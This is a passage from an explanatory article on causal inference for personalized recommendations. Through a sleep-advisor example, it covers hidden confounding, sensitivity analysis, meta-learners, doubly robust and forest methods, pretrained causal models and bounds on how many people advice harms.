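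An analyst could give the records some weight by assuming that their biases average out to zero, but there is usually no reason to believe that. In the sleep example, the bias is +24 points in both groups. The analyst might instead try to estimate the average bias from the same studies. Wu and colleagues prove that the estimate of θ then remains exactly the same as the experiment's estimate while the calculated uncertainty shrinks, so the analyst becomes more confident without having learned anything.

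Their solution is to collect *calibration studies*, which are observational studies of actions known to have no effect. Any effect these studies find is bias, so together they show how large the bias usually is and how much it varies. Suppose an experimenter randomly assigns about 90 shift workers to the two kinds of advice and estimates an effect of −10 points, with a standard error of 10. The estimate from the records is +4, with almost no random error. Calibration studies show an average bias of +24 points with a standard deviation of 10, so the corrected estimate from the records is −20, with an uncertainty of 10. Because the two estimates are equally uncertain, they are weighted equally, giving a combined estimate of −15 with a standard error of about 7, which is as precise as an experiment twice the size.

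The calculation holds only if the biases in the calibration studies come from the same distribution as the bias in the records. Motivated people may also be more likely to buy a useless sleep supplement, but whether motivation affects that choice as much as it affects choosing the schedule is a matter of judgement. The experiment has a drawback too, since some people get advice that turns out to be worse for them. If the advisor serves many kinds of people, the experiment also needs enough participants of each kind to estimate how the advice affects them.

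### Using accidents that change people's choices

An *instrumental variable* is something that changes which action people take, affects the outcome in no other way, and is unrelated to hidden traits. Suppose that, for technical reasons, the sleep app lists the schedule first on some days and relaxation first on others. Among shift workers, 60% choose the schedule when it is listed first and 40% when it is listed second. A month later, 38% of those who saw the schedule first sleep well, compared with 42% of those who saw it second.

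Motivated people are equally common in both groups, so the 4-point difference must come from the extra 20% of people who chose the schedule. Dividing −4 points by 0.2 gives −20 points, which is the true effect, even though the records don't include motivation.

The division magnifies errors as well. With 400 shift workers split evenly between the two orders, the standard error of this estimate is about 25 points. If seeing the schedule first makes people take sleep more seriously, and this improves their sleep by 2 points whatever they choose, the estimate changes from −20 to −10. The ratio also may not apply to every shift worker. If the schedule's effect varies between people, the ratio is the average effect on those whose choice depends on the order of the list, provided that nobody chooses the schedule only when it is listed second. People whose choice depends on the order are probably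 undecided, and the schedule may work differently for people with firm preferences.

An analyst who can't defend all these assumptions may still be able to use an instrument to narrow the range of possible effects. *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding* (2024) uses instruments this way to compare decision rules and offers sensitivity analysis as an alternative.

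### How much hidden confounding would change the advice

*Sensitivity analysis* starts by admitting that there may be a hidden confounder and asks how strong it would have to be to overturn a conclusion. A common version is the *marginal sensitivity model*, which the statistician Zhiqiang Tan introduced in 2006. Dorn and Guo (2021), in *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing*, state its one assumption: among people with the same recorded traits, learning everything hidden about a person would change their odds of taking an action by at most a factor of Λ. In symbols,

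1/Λ ≤ [e(x, u) / (1 − e(x, u))] ÷ [e(x) / (1 − e(x))] ≤ Λ,

where e(x) is the probability of choosing the schedule given the recorded traits x, and e(x, u) is the probability given the hidden traits u as well. If Λ = 1, there is no hidden confounding.

In the sleep example, half of each work group chose the schedule, so the odds are 1 to 1. If Λ = 2, hidden traits can raise them to 2 to 1 or lower them to 1 to 2. The calculation for day workers goes as follows:

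1. Of the day workers who chose the schedule, 72% slept well and 28% badly. Nobody knows how those who chose relaxation would have slept on the schedule.
2. By Bayes' rule, the limit on the odds also limits this unknown. The share who would sleep badly can be at most twice and at least half of 28%, so it lies between 14% and 56%. Between 44% and 86% would therefore sleep well. The same limit on the 72% who slept well allows a range from 36% to 100%, so it rules out nothing more.
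3. Each kind of advice attracted half the day workers. If all of them followed the schedule, the share sleeping well would be between (72 + 44)/2 = 58% and (72 + 86)/2 = 79%.
4. The same steps for relaxation start from the 28% who slept well on it and give a range from 21% to 42%.
5. The effect of the schedule is therefore at least 58 − 42 = +16 points and at most 79 − 21 = +58 points.

| Largest change in the odds | Effect for day workers | Effect for shift workers |
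|---|---|---|
| None (Λ = 1) | +44 | +4 |
| Factor of 2 | +16 to +58 | −22 to +28 |
| Factor of 4 | −10 to +65 | −35 to +40 |
| Truth | +20 | −20 |

At a factor of 2, the schedule is still the better advice for day workers, but an analyst can no longer tell from the records which advice is better for shift workers. The conclusion for day workers holds up to a factor of about 2.6, while the one for shift workers fails at about 1.1. In this example, motivation changes the odds from 1:1 to 4:1, so the correct factor is 4. An analyst who knew that could not tell from the records which advice is better for either group.

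These ranges are *sharp*, meaning no narrower range is certain to contain the truth under the same assumption. An unnecessarily wide range can make a sound conclusion look fragile. Dorn and Guo showed that an influential earlier method gave ranges that were too wide even with unlimited data. *B-Learner* (Oprescu, Dorn and colleagues, 2023) estimates sharp ranges for conditional effects using any standard machine-learning method.

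The data don't determine Λ, so someone has to choose it. One way is to leave out each recorded trait in turn, see how much the odds of treatment change, and ask whether a hidden trait could plausibly matter more. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2018), in *Interval Estimation of Individual-Level Causal Effects Under Unobserved Confounding*, did this with data from the Women's Health Initiative, an American study that included both a trial of hormone therapy after the menopause and a large set of observational records. They estimated how the effect of hormones on blood pressure varied with age. The records suggested a clear benefit for women aged 62 to 73. The trial showed the opposite pattern: hormones reduced blood pressure only among the youngest women and had no detectable effect above 67.

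An analyst with only the records would have recommended hormones to the wrong age group, even after adjusting for about 30 recorded variables. A sensitivity analysis would have revealed the risk of error, because at Λ = 1.22 the range included zero for nearly all the women. The most influential recorded variable, an indicator for smoking one to four cigarettes a day, changed the odds by a factor of up to 1.17, so a hidden trait only slightly more influential could have accounted for the result. Oprescu and colleagues point out that this method's ranges are wider than necessary, so the true value of Λ at which the range reaches zero may be somewhat above 1.22.

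Kallus and colleagues also derive a rule for giving advice from such ranges. The advisor recommends an action when every value in the range favours it, and otherwise falls back on what it would have recommended without the data. They prove that this rule minimizes the largest possible loss compared with the fallback. In the sleep example with Λ = 2, the advisor would recommend the schedule to day workers and give shift workers the usual advice. This protects shift workers only if the usual advice is reasonable. If the usual advice is to follow the schedule, they still get the harmful advice.

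A randomized trial can provide only a lower bound on Λ. *Hidden yet quantifiable* (De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues, 2023) looks for the smallest Λ at which the range from the records includes the effect found in the trial. For example, if a large sleep experiment found the true effects of +20 and −20, it would rule out any factor below about 1.86. This bound is far below the true factor of 4 because the model allows for a hidden trait that almost completely determines how a person sleeps, and such a trait could explain the error with only a small change in the odds. Motivation is a weaker predictor of sleep, and causes the same error only because it affects the choice so strongly.

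De Bartolomeis and colleagues tested their method on heart disease in the Women's Health Initiative. When the records included women who had already taken hormones for up to 20 years, the method flagged the records as unreliable because the lower bound, 1.22, exceeded the 1.16 needed to overturn the observational result. It did not flag the records when the analysis included only women who had not taken hormones before, but this was weak reassurance because a factor of just 1.02 would have overturned that result.

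The method also assumes that conditional effects are the same in the trial and in the records, so it can wrongly flag a real difference between the two populations as confounding. Because it compares average effects, it also misses biases that cancel out, as De Bartolomeis and colleagues warn. This is a serious gap for individualized advice, because the records could overstate the schedule's benefit for day workers, understate it for shift workers, and still match the trial on average.

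The marginal sensitivity model uses a single limit, Λ, for everyone. If a few people's choices depend heavily on something hidden, the analyst can be forced to choose a large Λ for the whole population, which makes the ranges too wide to be useful. *Robust Sensitivity Analysis via Augmented Percentile Bootstrap* (2025) relaxes the single limit by letting the strength of confounding vary. It also allows some people to always or never take the action because of something hidden, which the original model rules out.

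### Outcomes that people record only when they return

Even when advice is assigned at random, the records can favor the wrong advice if people's outcomes affect whether they are recorded. Suppose 200 shift workers are assigned at random, 100 to the schedule and 100 to relaxation. On the schedule, 30 sleep well and 70 badly. Most of the bad sleepers give up on the app, so after a month 24 of the good sleepers but only 14 of the bad ones fill in its sleep diary. On relaxation, 50 sleep well and 50 badly, and half of each group fill it in. In the diaries, 63% of people on the schedule sleep well (24 of 38), compared with 50% of people on relaxation (25 of 50), so the schedule looks better even though fewer people slept well on it. Medical records can instead overrepresent bad outcomes, because people tend to see a doctor when they feel unwell.

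*Estimating individualized treatment rules in longitudinal studies with covariate-driven observation times* (Coulombe, Moodie and colleagues, 2023) corrects for this with two sets of weights. The first gives more weight to people whose treatment was unlikely given their traits, which corrects for measured confounding. The second gives more weight to outcomes recorded when a recording was unlikely. If smokers see the doctor twice as often as otherwise similar non-smokers, each measurement from a smoker counts half as much. A weighted regression then estimates how the treatment's effect varies with a person's traits, and the rule recommends whichever treatment has the better predicted outcome.

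In simulations with 250 or 500 patients, rules from this method chose the wrong treatment in 0 to 6% of cases when the important parts of the models were correct. Methods that ignored the timing of visits, or modelled it badly, chose the wrong treatment in up to 25% of cases and were still biased even with 50,000 patients.

Coulombe and colleagues then used British medical records to learn a rule for choosing between two antidepressants, citalopram and fluoxetine, to avoid harmful changes in weight. Of the 195,362 patients who started one of the drugs, only 31,120, or 16%, had their weight recorded again during follow-up. Doctors were more likely to record it for smokers and people taking antipsychotics, and less likely for men and people on citalopram. The learned rule raised the average predicted score from 99.06 to 99.11, on a scale where patients typically differed by about 8 points.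 Rules learned without correcting for uneven recording, confounding, or both gave almost the same predicted result. Coulombe and colleagues suggest that in these data visits depended only weakly on patients' traits and that confounding was minor.

The method can't handle cases where the outcome itself determines whether anyone records it, as when people stop filling in the sleep diary because they sleep badly. It could help there only if something else in the records, such as phone use at three in the morning, accounted for who stopped. Coulombe and colleagues also stopped following patients who quit or switched drugs, and assumed that those patients' weight would have changed like that of similar patients who continued. That assumption fails when someone quits because of weight gain. *Assessing the robustness of heterogeneous treatment effects in survival analysis* (2025) drops the assumption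 for studies of how long people survive or stay well, and calculates a range for each conditional effect instead of a single figure.

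## Estimating how effects differ between people

If the four conditions hold and work pattern is the only trait in the records, the designers of the sleep advisor can find each conditional effect by subtracting one average from another. Real records contain many more traits. Ten yes-or-no traits make 1,024 kinds of people, so 1,000 records contain less than one person of each kind on average. The designers therefore need a statistical model that estimates the effect for each person using data from people who are similar but not identical. Most machine-learning methods train models to predict outcomes, but an advisor needs an estimate of the difference between two outcomes.

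### Why good predictions can give bad advice

Suppose that 52% of older day workers would sleep well under the schedule and 48% under relaxation, and that two models estimate these figures.

| | Under the schedule | Under relaxation | Effect of the schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 52% | 48% | +4 |
| Model A | 57% | 53% | +4 |
| Model B | 49% | 51% | −2 |

Model B predicts outcomes more accurately than Model A, with errors of 3 points rather than 5. But when an analyst estimates an effect by subtracting one of a model's predictions from the other, Model A's errors cancel, while Model B's add up and reverse the advice.

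Analysts usually compare models by testing them on people left out of the training data. *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests* (Wager and Athey, 2015) points out that this doesn't work directly for effects, because each person in the test set also has only one observed outcome. A test of predictions would favour Model B.

An advisor can also go wrong by focusing on the people with the worst predicted outcomes, who aren't always the people it can help most. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (2023) compared ways of choosing which American students should get reminders to renew their financial aid. Reminding the students least likely to apply on time worked worse than reminding those with a middling likelihood. Some of the least likely students presumably wouldn't have applied on time even with a reminder.

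### Separate and single outcome models

The simplest estimator fits one model to the people who followed the schedule and another to those who did relaxation exercises, then subtracts one model's predictions from the other's. *Meta-learners for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Machine Learning* (Künzel, Sekhon and colleagues, 2017) calls this the *T-learner*, where the T stands for "two". It does well when both groups are large and outcomes follow different patterns under the two actions.

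Fitting a separate model to each group and subtracting their predictions works badly when one group is small. Suppose each extra decade of age lowers the chance of sleeping well by 10 points under either kind of advice. A model fitted to thousands of relaxation users might estimate 9 points. A model fitted to a few dozen schedule users might estimate only 4, because most methods pull weakly supported patterns toward zero to avoid fitting noise. Subtracting then gives the schedule a false gain of 5 points over relaxation with every decade of age. *Quasi-Oracle Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (Nie and Wager, 2017) describes the same problem in linear models, where pulling each model toward zero separately can push their difference away from zero.

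The *S-learner* fits a single model to everyone's data, with the action as an input. The estimated effect for a person is the difference between the model's predictions under two actions, with that person's other inputs held fixed. This works well when the choice of advice makes no difference for most people. However, if people's traits predict sleep much better than the action does, the fitted model may depend too little on the action, and its estimated effects are then too close to zero.

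Künzel and colleagues propose a third method, the *X-learner*, for cases where one group is much larger than the other. If few people followed the schedule, it works as follows:

1. Fit a separate outcome model to each group.
2. For each schedule user, subtract the predicted outcome under relaxation from the outcome they actually had. For each relaxation user, subtract the actual outcome from the predicted outcome under the schedule.
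3. In each group, fit a model that predicts these differences from people's traits.
4. Average the two models, giving more weight to the one fitted to schedule users, because its differences rely on the well-estimated predictions for relaxation.

The model in step 3 can be simple even if outcomes depend on traits in a complicated way. In simulations by Künzel and colleagues, no method was always best, but the X-learner was never the worst. They recommend it unless the analyst strongly believes that most effects are zero.

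### The R-learner

Nie and Wager's *R-learner* removes the predictable part of both the outcome and the action before it looks for effects. It uses two functions: m(x), the mean outcome among people with traits x whatever they did, and e(x), their probability of choosing the schedule. With A = 1 for the schedule and A = 0 for relaxation, the conditional effect τ(x) satisfies

Y − m(X) = (A − e(X)) · τ(X) + noise.

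In the first set of records, 300 of the 400 shift workers chose the schedule, so e = 0.75. The rate of good sleep was 30% on the schedule and 50% on relaxation, so m = 0.75 × 30 + 0.25 × 50 = 35%. The rate for schedule users was 5 points below this mean, and their action was 0.25 above its expected value. Dividing −5 by 0.25 gives −20 points. The rate for relaxation users was 15 points above the mean, and their action was 0.75 below its expected value, which again gives −20.

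With many traits, the analyst first estimates m and e with any good prediction method, then chooses the function τ that minimizes

(1/n) Σ [(Yᵢ − m̂(Xᵢ)) − (Aᵢ − ê(Xᵢ)) · τ(Xᵢ)]²,

plus a penalty for complexity. The estimates m̂ and ê for each person come from models trained without that person's record. *Dirichlet-Tree Allocation Priors for Bayesian Causal Forests* (2026) shows that this is the same as a regression that predicts (Y − m̂)/(A − ê) with weights (A − ê)². People whose choice was almost certain in advance therefore count for little, which is sensible because their records contain hardly any comparison between the two actions.

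An analyst can also use the loss to test effect estimates indirectly, by computing it on held-out people and keeping the τ with the lowest loss. Nie and Wager prove that, for one class of methods, moderately accurate estimates of m and e are enough for τ to reach the same error bounds as if both were known exactly. The R-learner therefore does well when effects follow a simpler pattern than outcomes.

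Modelling the choice of action matters in practice. Nie and Wager use data on 1.9 million Americans from a study of phone calls that encouraged people to vote. The experimenters had called some kinds of people more often than others. If the analysis ignores this, a call appears to raise turnout by 4 percentage points, but correcting for it shows that any effect was below 1 point.

### The doubly robust pseudo-outcome

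Kennedy (2020), in *Optimal Doubly Robust Estimation of Heterogeneous Causal Effects*, studies a method that gives each person an artificial outcome whose average equals the conditional effect. The formula is

φ = (A − e(X)) / [e(X)(1 − e(X))] · (Y − μ_A(X)) + μ₁(X) − μ₀(X),

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the predicted outcomes under the schedule and relaxation, and μ_A is the prediction for the action the person took. The last two terms are the T-learner's estimate, and the first term corrects it using the prediction errors in the records. The analyst then regresses φ on people's traits, using different records from those that trained e and μ.

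Suppose an outcome model wrongly predicts that 45% of shift workers sleep well under the schedule, when the truth is 30%, but correctly predicts 50% for relaxation. The T-learner would estimate an effect of −5 points. The correction works like this:

- For schedule users, the multiplier is 0.25/0.1875 = 1.33 and the average prediction error is −15 points, so the average of φ is 1.33 × (−15) − 5 = −25.
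- For relaxation users, the average prediction error is zero, so the average of φ is −5.
- Three-quarters of shift workers are schedule users, so the overall average is 0.75 × (−25) + 0.25 × (−5) = −20, the true effect.

If instead the outcome model were right and e were wrong, the prediction errors would average zero in both groups and the estimate would still be −20. Statisticians call the method *doubly robust* because it protects against a mistake in either model alone. It does not protect against a missing confounder such as motivation, which would make both models wrong.

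Kennedy illustrates the advantage with simulated data in which outcomes follow the same jagged curve under both actions, so the effect is zero everywhere. One action is rare on the left of the curve and the other is rare on the right, so separate outcome models smooth the curve differently, and subtracting one from the other produces many false effects. Over 500 simulations, the doubly robust method reduced the squared bias by a factor of about 100.

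The method works poorly for rare actions. If only 2% of a group chose the schedule, the multiplier for that 2% is 50, so a few people who happened to sleep well can dominate the estimate.

### Causal forests and honest splitting

A *causal tree* repeatedly divides people by their traits, for example into day and shift workers and then by age, looking for divisions that make the estimated effects differ as much as possible between groups. The estimate for a new person is the difference in average outcome between the two actions in that person's final group. Wager and Athey's *causal forest* averages many such trees, each grown on a random part of the data. They prove that its estimates have approximately normal errors in large samples, so an analyst can attach a confidence interval to each one. *Estimating Treatment Effects with Causal Forests* (Athey and Wager, 2019) adds estimated probabilities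 of treatment to make forests more robust to confounding.

Searching for differences biases the estimates. A tree that tries hundreds of divisions will find some groups in which people on the schedule happened to sleep unusually well. If it then uses the same people to estimate the effect, the estimate will include this chance difference as a benefit of the schedule. *Honest* trees avoid this by using one part of the data to choose the groups and another to estimate the effects within them.

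Honesty is the default in widely used software, but it leaves less data both for choosing how to divide people into groups and for estimating the effect in each group. Hou and Fernández-Loría (2025), in *Honesty in Causal Forests*, compared honest and ordinary forests on 7,500 benchmark datasets. Honest forests did reasonably well when differences between people were small or hard to detect. When the differences were large, honest forests could need up to 27% more data to match the accuracy of ordinary forests, because they missed real divisions. Hou and Fernández-Loría therefore recommend choosing between the two by how well they perform. They measured how accurately the forests estimated each person's effect, so their result is a weaker argument against honesty when the analyst needs trustworthy confidence intervals.

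| Method | Does well when | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Separate outcome models (T-learner) | Both groups are large and outcomes follow different patterns | False differences when one group is small |
| Single outcome model (S-learner) | Most effects are near zero | Missing real effects |
| X-learner | One group is much larger | Errors in the outcome models carry over |
| R-learner | Effects are simpler than outcomes | Little information where nearly everyone chose the same action |
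| Doubly robust pseudo-outcome | Either the outcome model or the choice model is good | Extreme weights for rare actions |
| Causal forest | There are many traits and plenty of data | Missing real divisions in small samples |

### Pretrained causal models

Since 2025, researchers have trained neural networks that estimate effects from a new dataset without further training. *Causal Foundation Models* (Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell, 2026) explains how developers train them. A program creates an artificial world, with equations that determine people's traits, choices and outcomes, and generates observational records from it. The program also calculates the true effects by setting each person's action in the equations. The network learns to predict those effects from the records alone. After training on a great many such worlds, it can estimate effects from a real dataset in one pass.

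Stith and colleagues compared three of these models with older estimators on data about a job-training programme. They used people's real traits but simulated the outcomes, so that the true effects on earnings were known and no confounder was missing. In the larger dataset, with 16,177 people, the typical error was $8,970 for the pretrained model CausalPFN and $9,040 for a carefully tuned T-learner. In the smaller one, the T-learner was slightly better. CausalPFN took 18 seconds and the T-learner half an hour. The other two models, Do-PFN and CausalFM (introduced in *Foundation Models for Causal Inference via Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, 2025), did worse, recovering only a small fraction of the average effect. Among the older methods, the doubly robust learner had the largest errors in individual estimates, so its theoretical advantages don't guarantee good results on a particular dataset.

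Speed would help an advisor that answers many different questions, but the advisor also needs to know how uncertain each answer is. *Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (Mourao, Hajage and colleagues, 2026) tested CausalPFN on data simulated from real medical records. With 200 patients per dataset, CausalPFN's 95% intervals contained the true average effect only 76% of the time, compared with 94.5% for a standard method based on logistic regression. Stith and colleagues note that the test may not have included CausalPFN's calibration step, which adjusts the intervals.

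Some of the error comes from the artificial worlds. A network trained mostly on worlds with little confounding corrects too weakly when a real dataset contains a lot. *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (2026) proposes a correction for average effects that resembles the one in the doubly robust formula. Ma and Wolfinger (2026), in *Data-informed Adaptation of Foundation Models for Causal Effect Estimation*, instead use a general pretrained model to represent each dataset in four ways, based for example on who chose which action or on how traits relate to outcomes. Their program picks the representation in which people close to each other have the most similar outcomes. The program had the best average rank on three standard benchmarks. But similar outcomes among neighbours are only evidence that the representation predicts outcomes well, which it could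 do even if the dataset had a hidden confounder.

Pretraining can't replace the conditions for identification. The records with hidden motivation look the same as records from a world where the schedule really helps shift workers by 4 points. Which world a network favors can depend only on how often each kind appeared in its training.

### Learning the rule directly

Recommending an action only requires knowing which one is better. In *Efficient augmentation and relaxation learning for individualized treatment rules using observational data*, Zhao, Laber and colleagues (2019) call methods that first model outcomes *indirect* and methods that search for the best rule *direct*. A direct method can ignore differences in sleep that don't change the advice.

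*Outcome weighted learning* turns the search into a classification problem. Each person becomes a training example, labelled with the action they took and weighted by their outcome divided by the probability of that action. The best rule d minimizes the total weight of the people it disagrees with:

E[Y · 1{A ≠ d(X)} / P(A | X)],

where 1{…} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Among the shift workers, 90 schedule users slept well, each with weight 1/0.75, for a total of 120. Fifty relaxation users slept well, each with weight 1/0.25, for a total of 200. A rule that recommends relaxation disagrees with the schedule users and pays 120, while a rule that recommends the schedule pays 200, so relaxation wins. Without the division, the schedule would have won by 90 to 50 just because more people tried it.

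Minimizing this quantity exactly is computationally hard, so analysts replace the all-or-nothing penalty with a smoother one. *Boosting Algorithms for Estimating Optimal Individualized Treatment Rules* (Wang, Fu and Loh, 2020) does this with large sets of decision trees, so the rule can depend on traits in complicated ways. The original method is also unstable, because it rewards a rule for matching the action taken by anyone who had a fairly good outcome, even if the other action would have been better for them. Zhao and colleagues reduce this problem by adding an outcome model. Their version finds the best rule in large samples if either the outcome model or the choice model is correct.

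A *policy tree* limits the search to rules that fit in a short chain of questions, such as "Do you work nights?" followed by "Do you wake before five?". People can read and question such a rule, but because it is short, it may choose the wrong action for some people. A related approach learns the choice among all the actions as a single task, dividing people into groups by which action is best for them. The usual procedure instead fits a separate outcome model for each action and picks the action with the highest prediction, which uses data to learn patterns that are the same for every action.

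With many traits, it's also hard to know which ones the rule depends on. Liang, Choi and colleagues (2022) developed a test for this in *Estimation and inference on high-dimensional individualized treatment rule in observational data*. The test splits the data so that errors in the outcome and choice models don't distort the result.

Direct methods have a drawback when an advisor's users want different things, because a directly learned rule has one set of utility weights built in. Using a rule learned for sleep, the advisor could tell the choir singer to follow the schedule but not how much it would help, which she needs to know before giving up the choir. With effect estimates, each user can apply their own weights.

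### What it costs to personalize further

An advisor could learn from a user's own experience as well as from recorded traits. Suppose it scores sleep from 0 to 1, and the schedule lowers evening workers' scores by 0.05 on average. True effects vary between these workers with a standard deviation of 0.1. Comparing one week on the schedule with one week on relaxation measures a worker's own effect with noise of 0.5, because sleep varies a lot from week to week for other reasons.

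The best estimate for one worker is a weighted average of the group's effect and the worker's own results. If both the effects and the noise follow normal distributions, the weight on the worker's own results after n comparisons is

0.1² / (0.1² + 0.5²/n) = n / (n + 25).

If a worker's own comparisons average +0.10 in favour of the schedule, the estimate changes as follows.

| Comparisons | Weight on the worker's own results | Estimated effect of the schedule |
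|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | −0.04 |
| 5 | 17% | −0.03 |
| 25 | 50% | +0.03 |
| 100 | 80% | +0.07 |

The worker's own data should get half the weight after 25 comparisons, which take nearly a year. If true effects varied half as much between people, it would take 100 comparisons. Statisticians call this weighting toward the group average *shrinkage*. Without it, the advisor would recommend whatever happened to work in the first fortnight.

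Personalization becomes more error-prone as the number of options grows. Suppose an advisor compares ten equally good pieces of advice and estimates the benefit of each with an independent standard error of 0.1. The highest estimate will exceed the truth by about 0.15 on average, so the advisor will report an advantage where none exists. The average overestimate is about 0.06 with two options and about 0.25 with a hundred. This matters for chatbots because they can generate any number of variants of their advice.

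Choosing the option with the highest estimate is still worthwhile when the options differ. If their true benefits also vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, that option will look about 0.22 better than average but actually be about 0.11 better. Shrinkage corrects this overestimate by halving every estimate's distance from the mean. It leaves the order unchanged if all the estimates are equally precise, but it can lower the rank of an option that did very well but was tried by only a few people.

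An analyst can use the data to estimate how much to shrink each group's estimate toward the mean. If the estimates for many groups have a standard deviation of 0.12 and sampling error alone would produce 0.10, the true effects have a standard deviation of only √(0.12² − 0.10²), or about 0.07. Each estimate should then keep about 31% of its distance from the mean. This is right on average across the groups, but groups with unusual true effects get estimates that are too close to the mean. Shrinking also doesn't correct for confounding, since a bias shared by every group remains in full.

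Sample splitting is the other common response. The analyst picks the best of the ten options using half the data and estimates its benefit using the other half, which had no influence on the choice. The estimate is right on average, but estimates from each half have a standard error of 0.14 instead of 0.10, so the analyst is more likely to pick the wrong option. Honest trees also split the data, with the same benefit and drawback.

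### How much useful variation there is

Estimating individual effects is worthwhile only if effects vary in ways that recorded traits can predict. Künzel and colleagues found such variation in a randomized experiment in Michigan. Before an election, 38,218 registered voters received a letter that listed their own and their neighbours' voting records and promised an update afterwards. Another 191,243 received nothing. The letter raised turnout by 8.1 points on average. The increase was especially large among people who had voted in three of the previous five elections, and there was some evidence that the letter lowered turnout among a small number who had voted in only one. Earlier analyses with simple linear models had missed these differences.

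In the study of student aid, by contrast, a causal forest found no evidence that reminders discouraged any students. When an action helps almost everyone, differences in its effect help decide whom to reach first with a limited budget, but they don't change what to advise each person.

Medical evidence is less encouraging. In 2017, Wallach and colleagues reviewed 117 claims of subgroup effects from randomized trials. Only 46 were supported by a statistical test of whether the effect differed between subgroups. Other researchers had tried to corroborate only five of those 46, and none of the attempts found a significant difference. Five is too few to estimate how often such findings hold up.

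Newer methods also have problems with replication. *Causal Machine Learning Methods for Estimating Personalised Treatment Effects* (2025) applied 17 methods, including T-, S-, X- and doubly robust learners, to two large stroke trials. None gave estimates that held up reliably in patients left out of the training data. The methods may have been inadequate, or there may have been little predictable variation in the treatment effects.

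Two kinds of test can help separate real differences from noise, and both work best on held-out data from a randomized experiment. A *calibration* test groups people by their predicted effect and compares the prediction with the actual difference in outcomes. If the advisor predicts a benefit of 25 points for the top fifth and the experiment shows 12, its estimates need more shrinkage. A *ranking* test checks only whether people with higher predictions benefit more. *Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects* (2021) calculates how much the average effect among the top-ranked fraction u of people exceeds the average effect for everyone, then takes a weighted average over all values of u.

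In the sleep example, a ranking that puts all the day workers first has an excess of 20 − 4 = 16 points for any u up to 60%, which then falls to zero at 100%, when the group includes everyone. With equal weights, the rank-weighted effect is about 12 points, while a random ranking would score zero. The measure does not depend on the size of the predictions, so an advisor could rank people perfectly and still exaggerate every benefit.

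Researchers disagree about whether the effects of antidepressants vary much between patients. If a drug helped some patients a lot and others not at all, one might expect symptom scores to vary more among patients on the drug than among those on placebo. Several meta-analyses have found that the spread is about the same in both groups. Sceptics conclude that the drugs may have roughly the same effect on everyone, and that doctors mistake ordinary changes in symptoms for individual responses to the drug.

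Similar variances are compatible with a constant effect but don't prove one. If scores have the same standard deviation σ under drug and placebo, and the correlation between a patient's two potential scores is ρ, the standard deviation of the individual effects is σ√(2(1 − ρ)), which is zero if ρ = 1. With σ = 8 points and ρ = 0.9, it is 3.6 points. If the average benefit is 2 points and effects follow a normal distribution, about 29% of patients would then do worse on the drug than on placebo. The spread of scores would still be the same under both treatments because patients who would have done badly on placebo would tend to benefit slightly more.

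The sleep example shows this even more clearly. The overall rates of 48% and 44% give variances of 0.48 × 0.52 and 0.44 × 0.56, which differ by about 1%, yet the conditional effects are +20 and −20 points. An analyst who looked only at the variances would see no reason to record who works shifts.

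## What the data cannot tell about one person

Even a perfect experiment with unlimited participants would show the designers of the sleep advisor only how common good sleep is under each kind of advice. It would not show how one person's two potential outcomes are related, for example whether the shift workers who sleep well on the schedule would also have slept well with relaxation.

The table describes two populations, each with 600 day workers and 400 shift workers. In population A, most people who sleep well under one kind of advice also sleep well under the other. In population B, nobody sleeps well under both.

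| | Day workers, A | Day workers, B | Shift workers, A | Shift workers, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep well under both | 240 | 0 | 120 | 0 |
| Only under the schedule | 120 | 360 | 0 | 120 |
| Only under relaxation | 0 | 240 | 80 | 200 |
| Under neither | 240 | 0 | 200 | 80 |

In both populations, 360 day workers and 120 shift workers would sleep well under the schedule, and 240 day workers and 200 shift workers would sleep well under relaxation. An experiment that gives each person one kind of advice therefore has the same expected results in A and B, however many people take part.

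Moving everyone from relaxation to the schedule would harm the 80 people in A and the 440 in B who sleep well only under relaxation. The best rule based on work pattern gives nobody in A the wrong advice, but it gives the wrong advice to 360 people in B, all of whom would have slept well on the other advice.

### Bounds on the share of people harmed

Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, proves that A and B are the extremes. Let μ(x, 1) be the share of people with traits x who would sleep well under the schedule, and μ(x, 0) the share who would under relaxation. The share of people harmed by a switch from relaxation to the schedule lies between

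E[max(μ(X, 0) − μ(X, 1), 0)] and E[min(μ(X, 0), 1 − μ(X, 1))],

and every value in between fits the data. The lower bound holds because if the rate of good sleep in a group falls by 20 points, the switch must have harmed at least 20% of the group. The upper bound holds because the switch can harm only people who sleep well on relaxation and badly on the schedule, so their share can't exceed either of those rates. For the sleep example this gives 0.4 × 20% = 8% and 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 50% = 44%.

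Under the best rule, the share of people who get the wrong advice lies between zero and the average, across people, of the smallest of μ(X, 0), 1 − μ(X, 0), μ(X, 1) and 1 − μ(X, 1). This upper limit is 40% for day workers, 30% for shift workers and 36% overall. An advisor that knew both outcomes for every person could therefore raise the share sleeping well from 56% to as much as 92%, or it might not raise it at all.

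Kallus also proves that the data determine the share harmed only if, for nearly every kind of person whose advice changes, the outcome under at least one of the two actions is certain. Recording traits that better predict sleep brings the data closer to that condition. Suppose the designers record why day workers sleep badly. Half have irregular bedtimes, and 90% of these would sleep well under the schedule but 20% under relaxation. The other half lie awake worrying, and 30% of these would sleep well under the schedule but 60% under relaxation. The averages for day workers are still 60% and 40%.

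Switching to the schedule can now harm at most 10% of the people with irregular bedtimes, because only 10% of them sleep badly on it. It must harm at least 30% of the worriers. For the whole population, the possible range for the share harmed narrows from 8–44% to 17–41%. The best rule now gives the worriers relaxation and is wrong for at most 24% of people instead of 36%.

Kallus applied the bounds to an experiment in which French job seekers got standard unemployment benefits, publicly run counselling or privately run counselling. The outcome was finding work within six months. Replacing private with public counselling slightly raised employment on average, so a government might make the change without expecting to hurt anyone. The lower bound on the share harmed was zero when calculated without job seekers' traits, but including the traits raised the bound and its whole confidence interval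 above zero. The same was true of moving people from standard benefits to either kind of counselling. Some people would therefore have found work within six months without counselling, but not with it.

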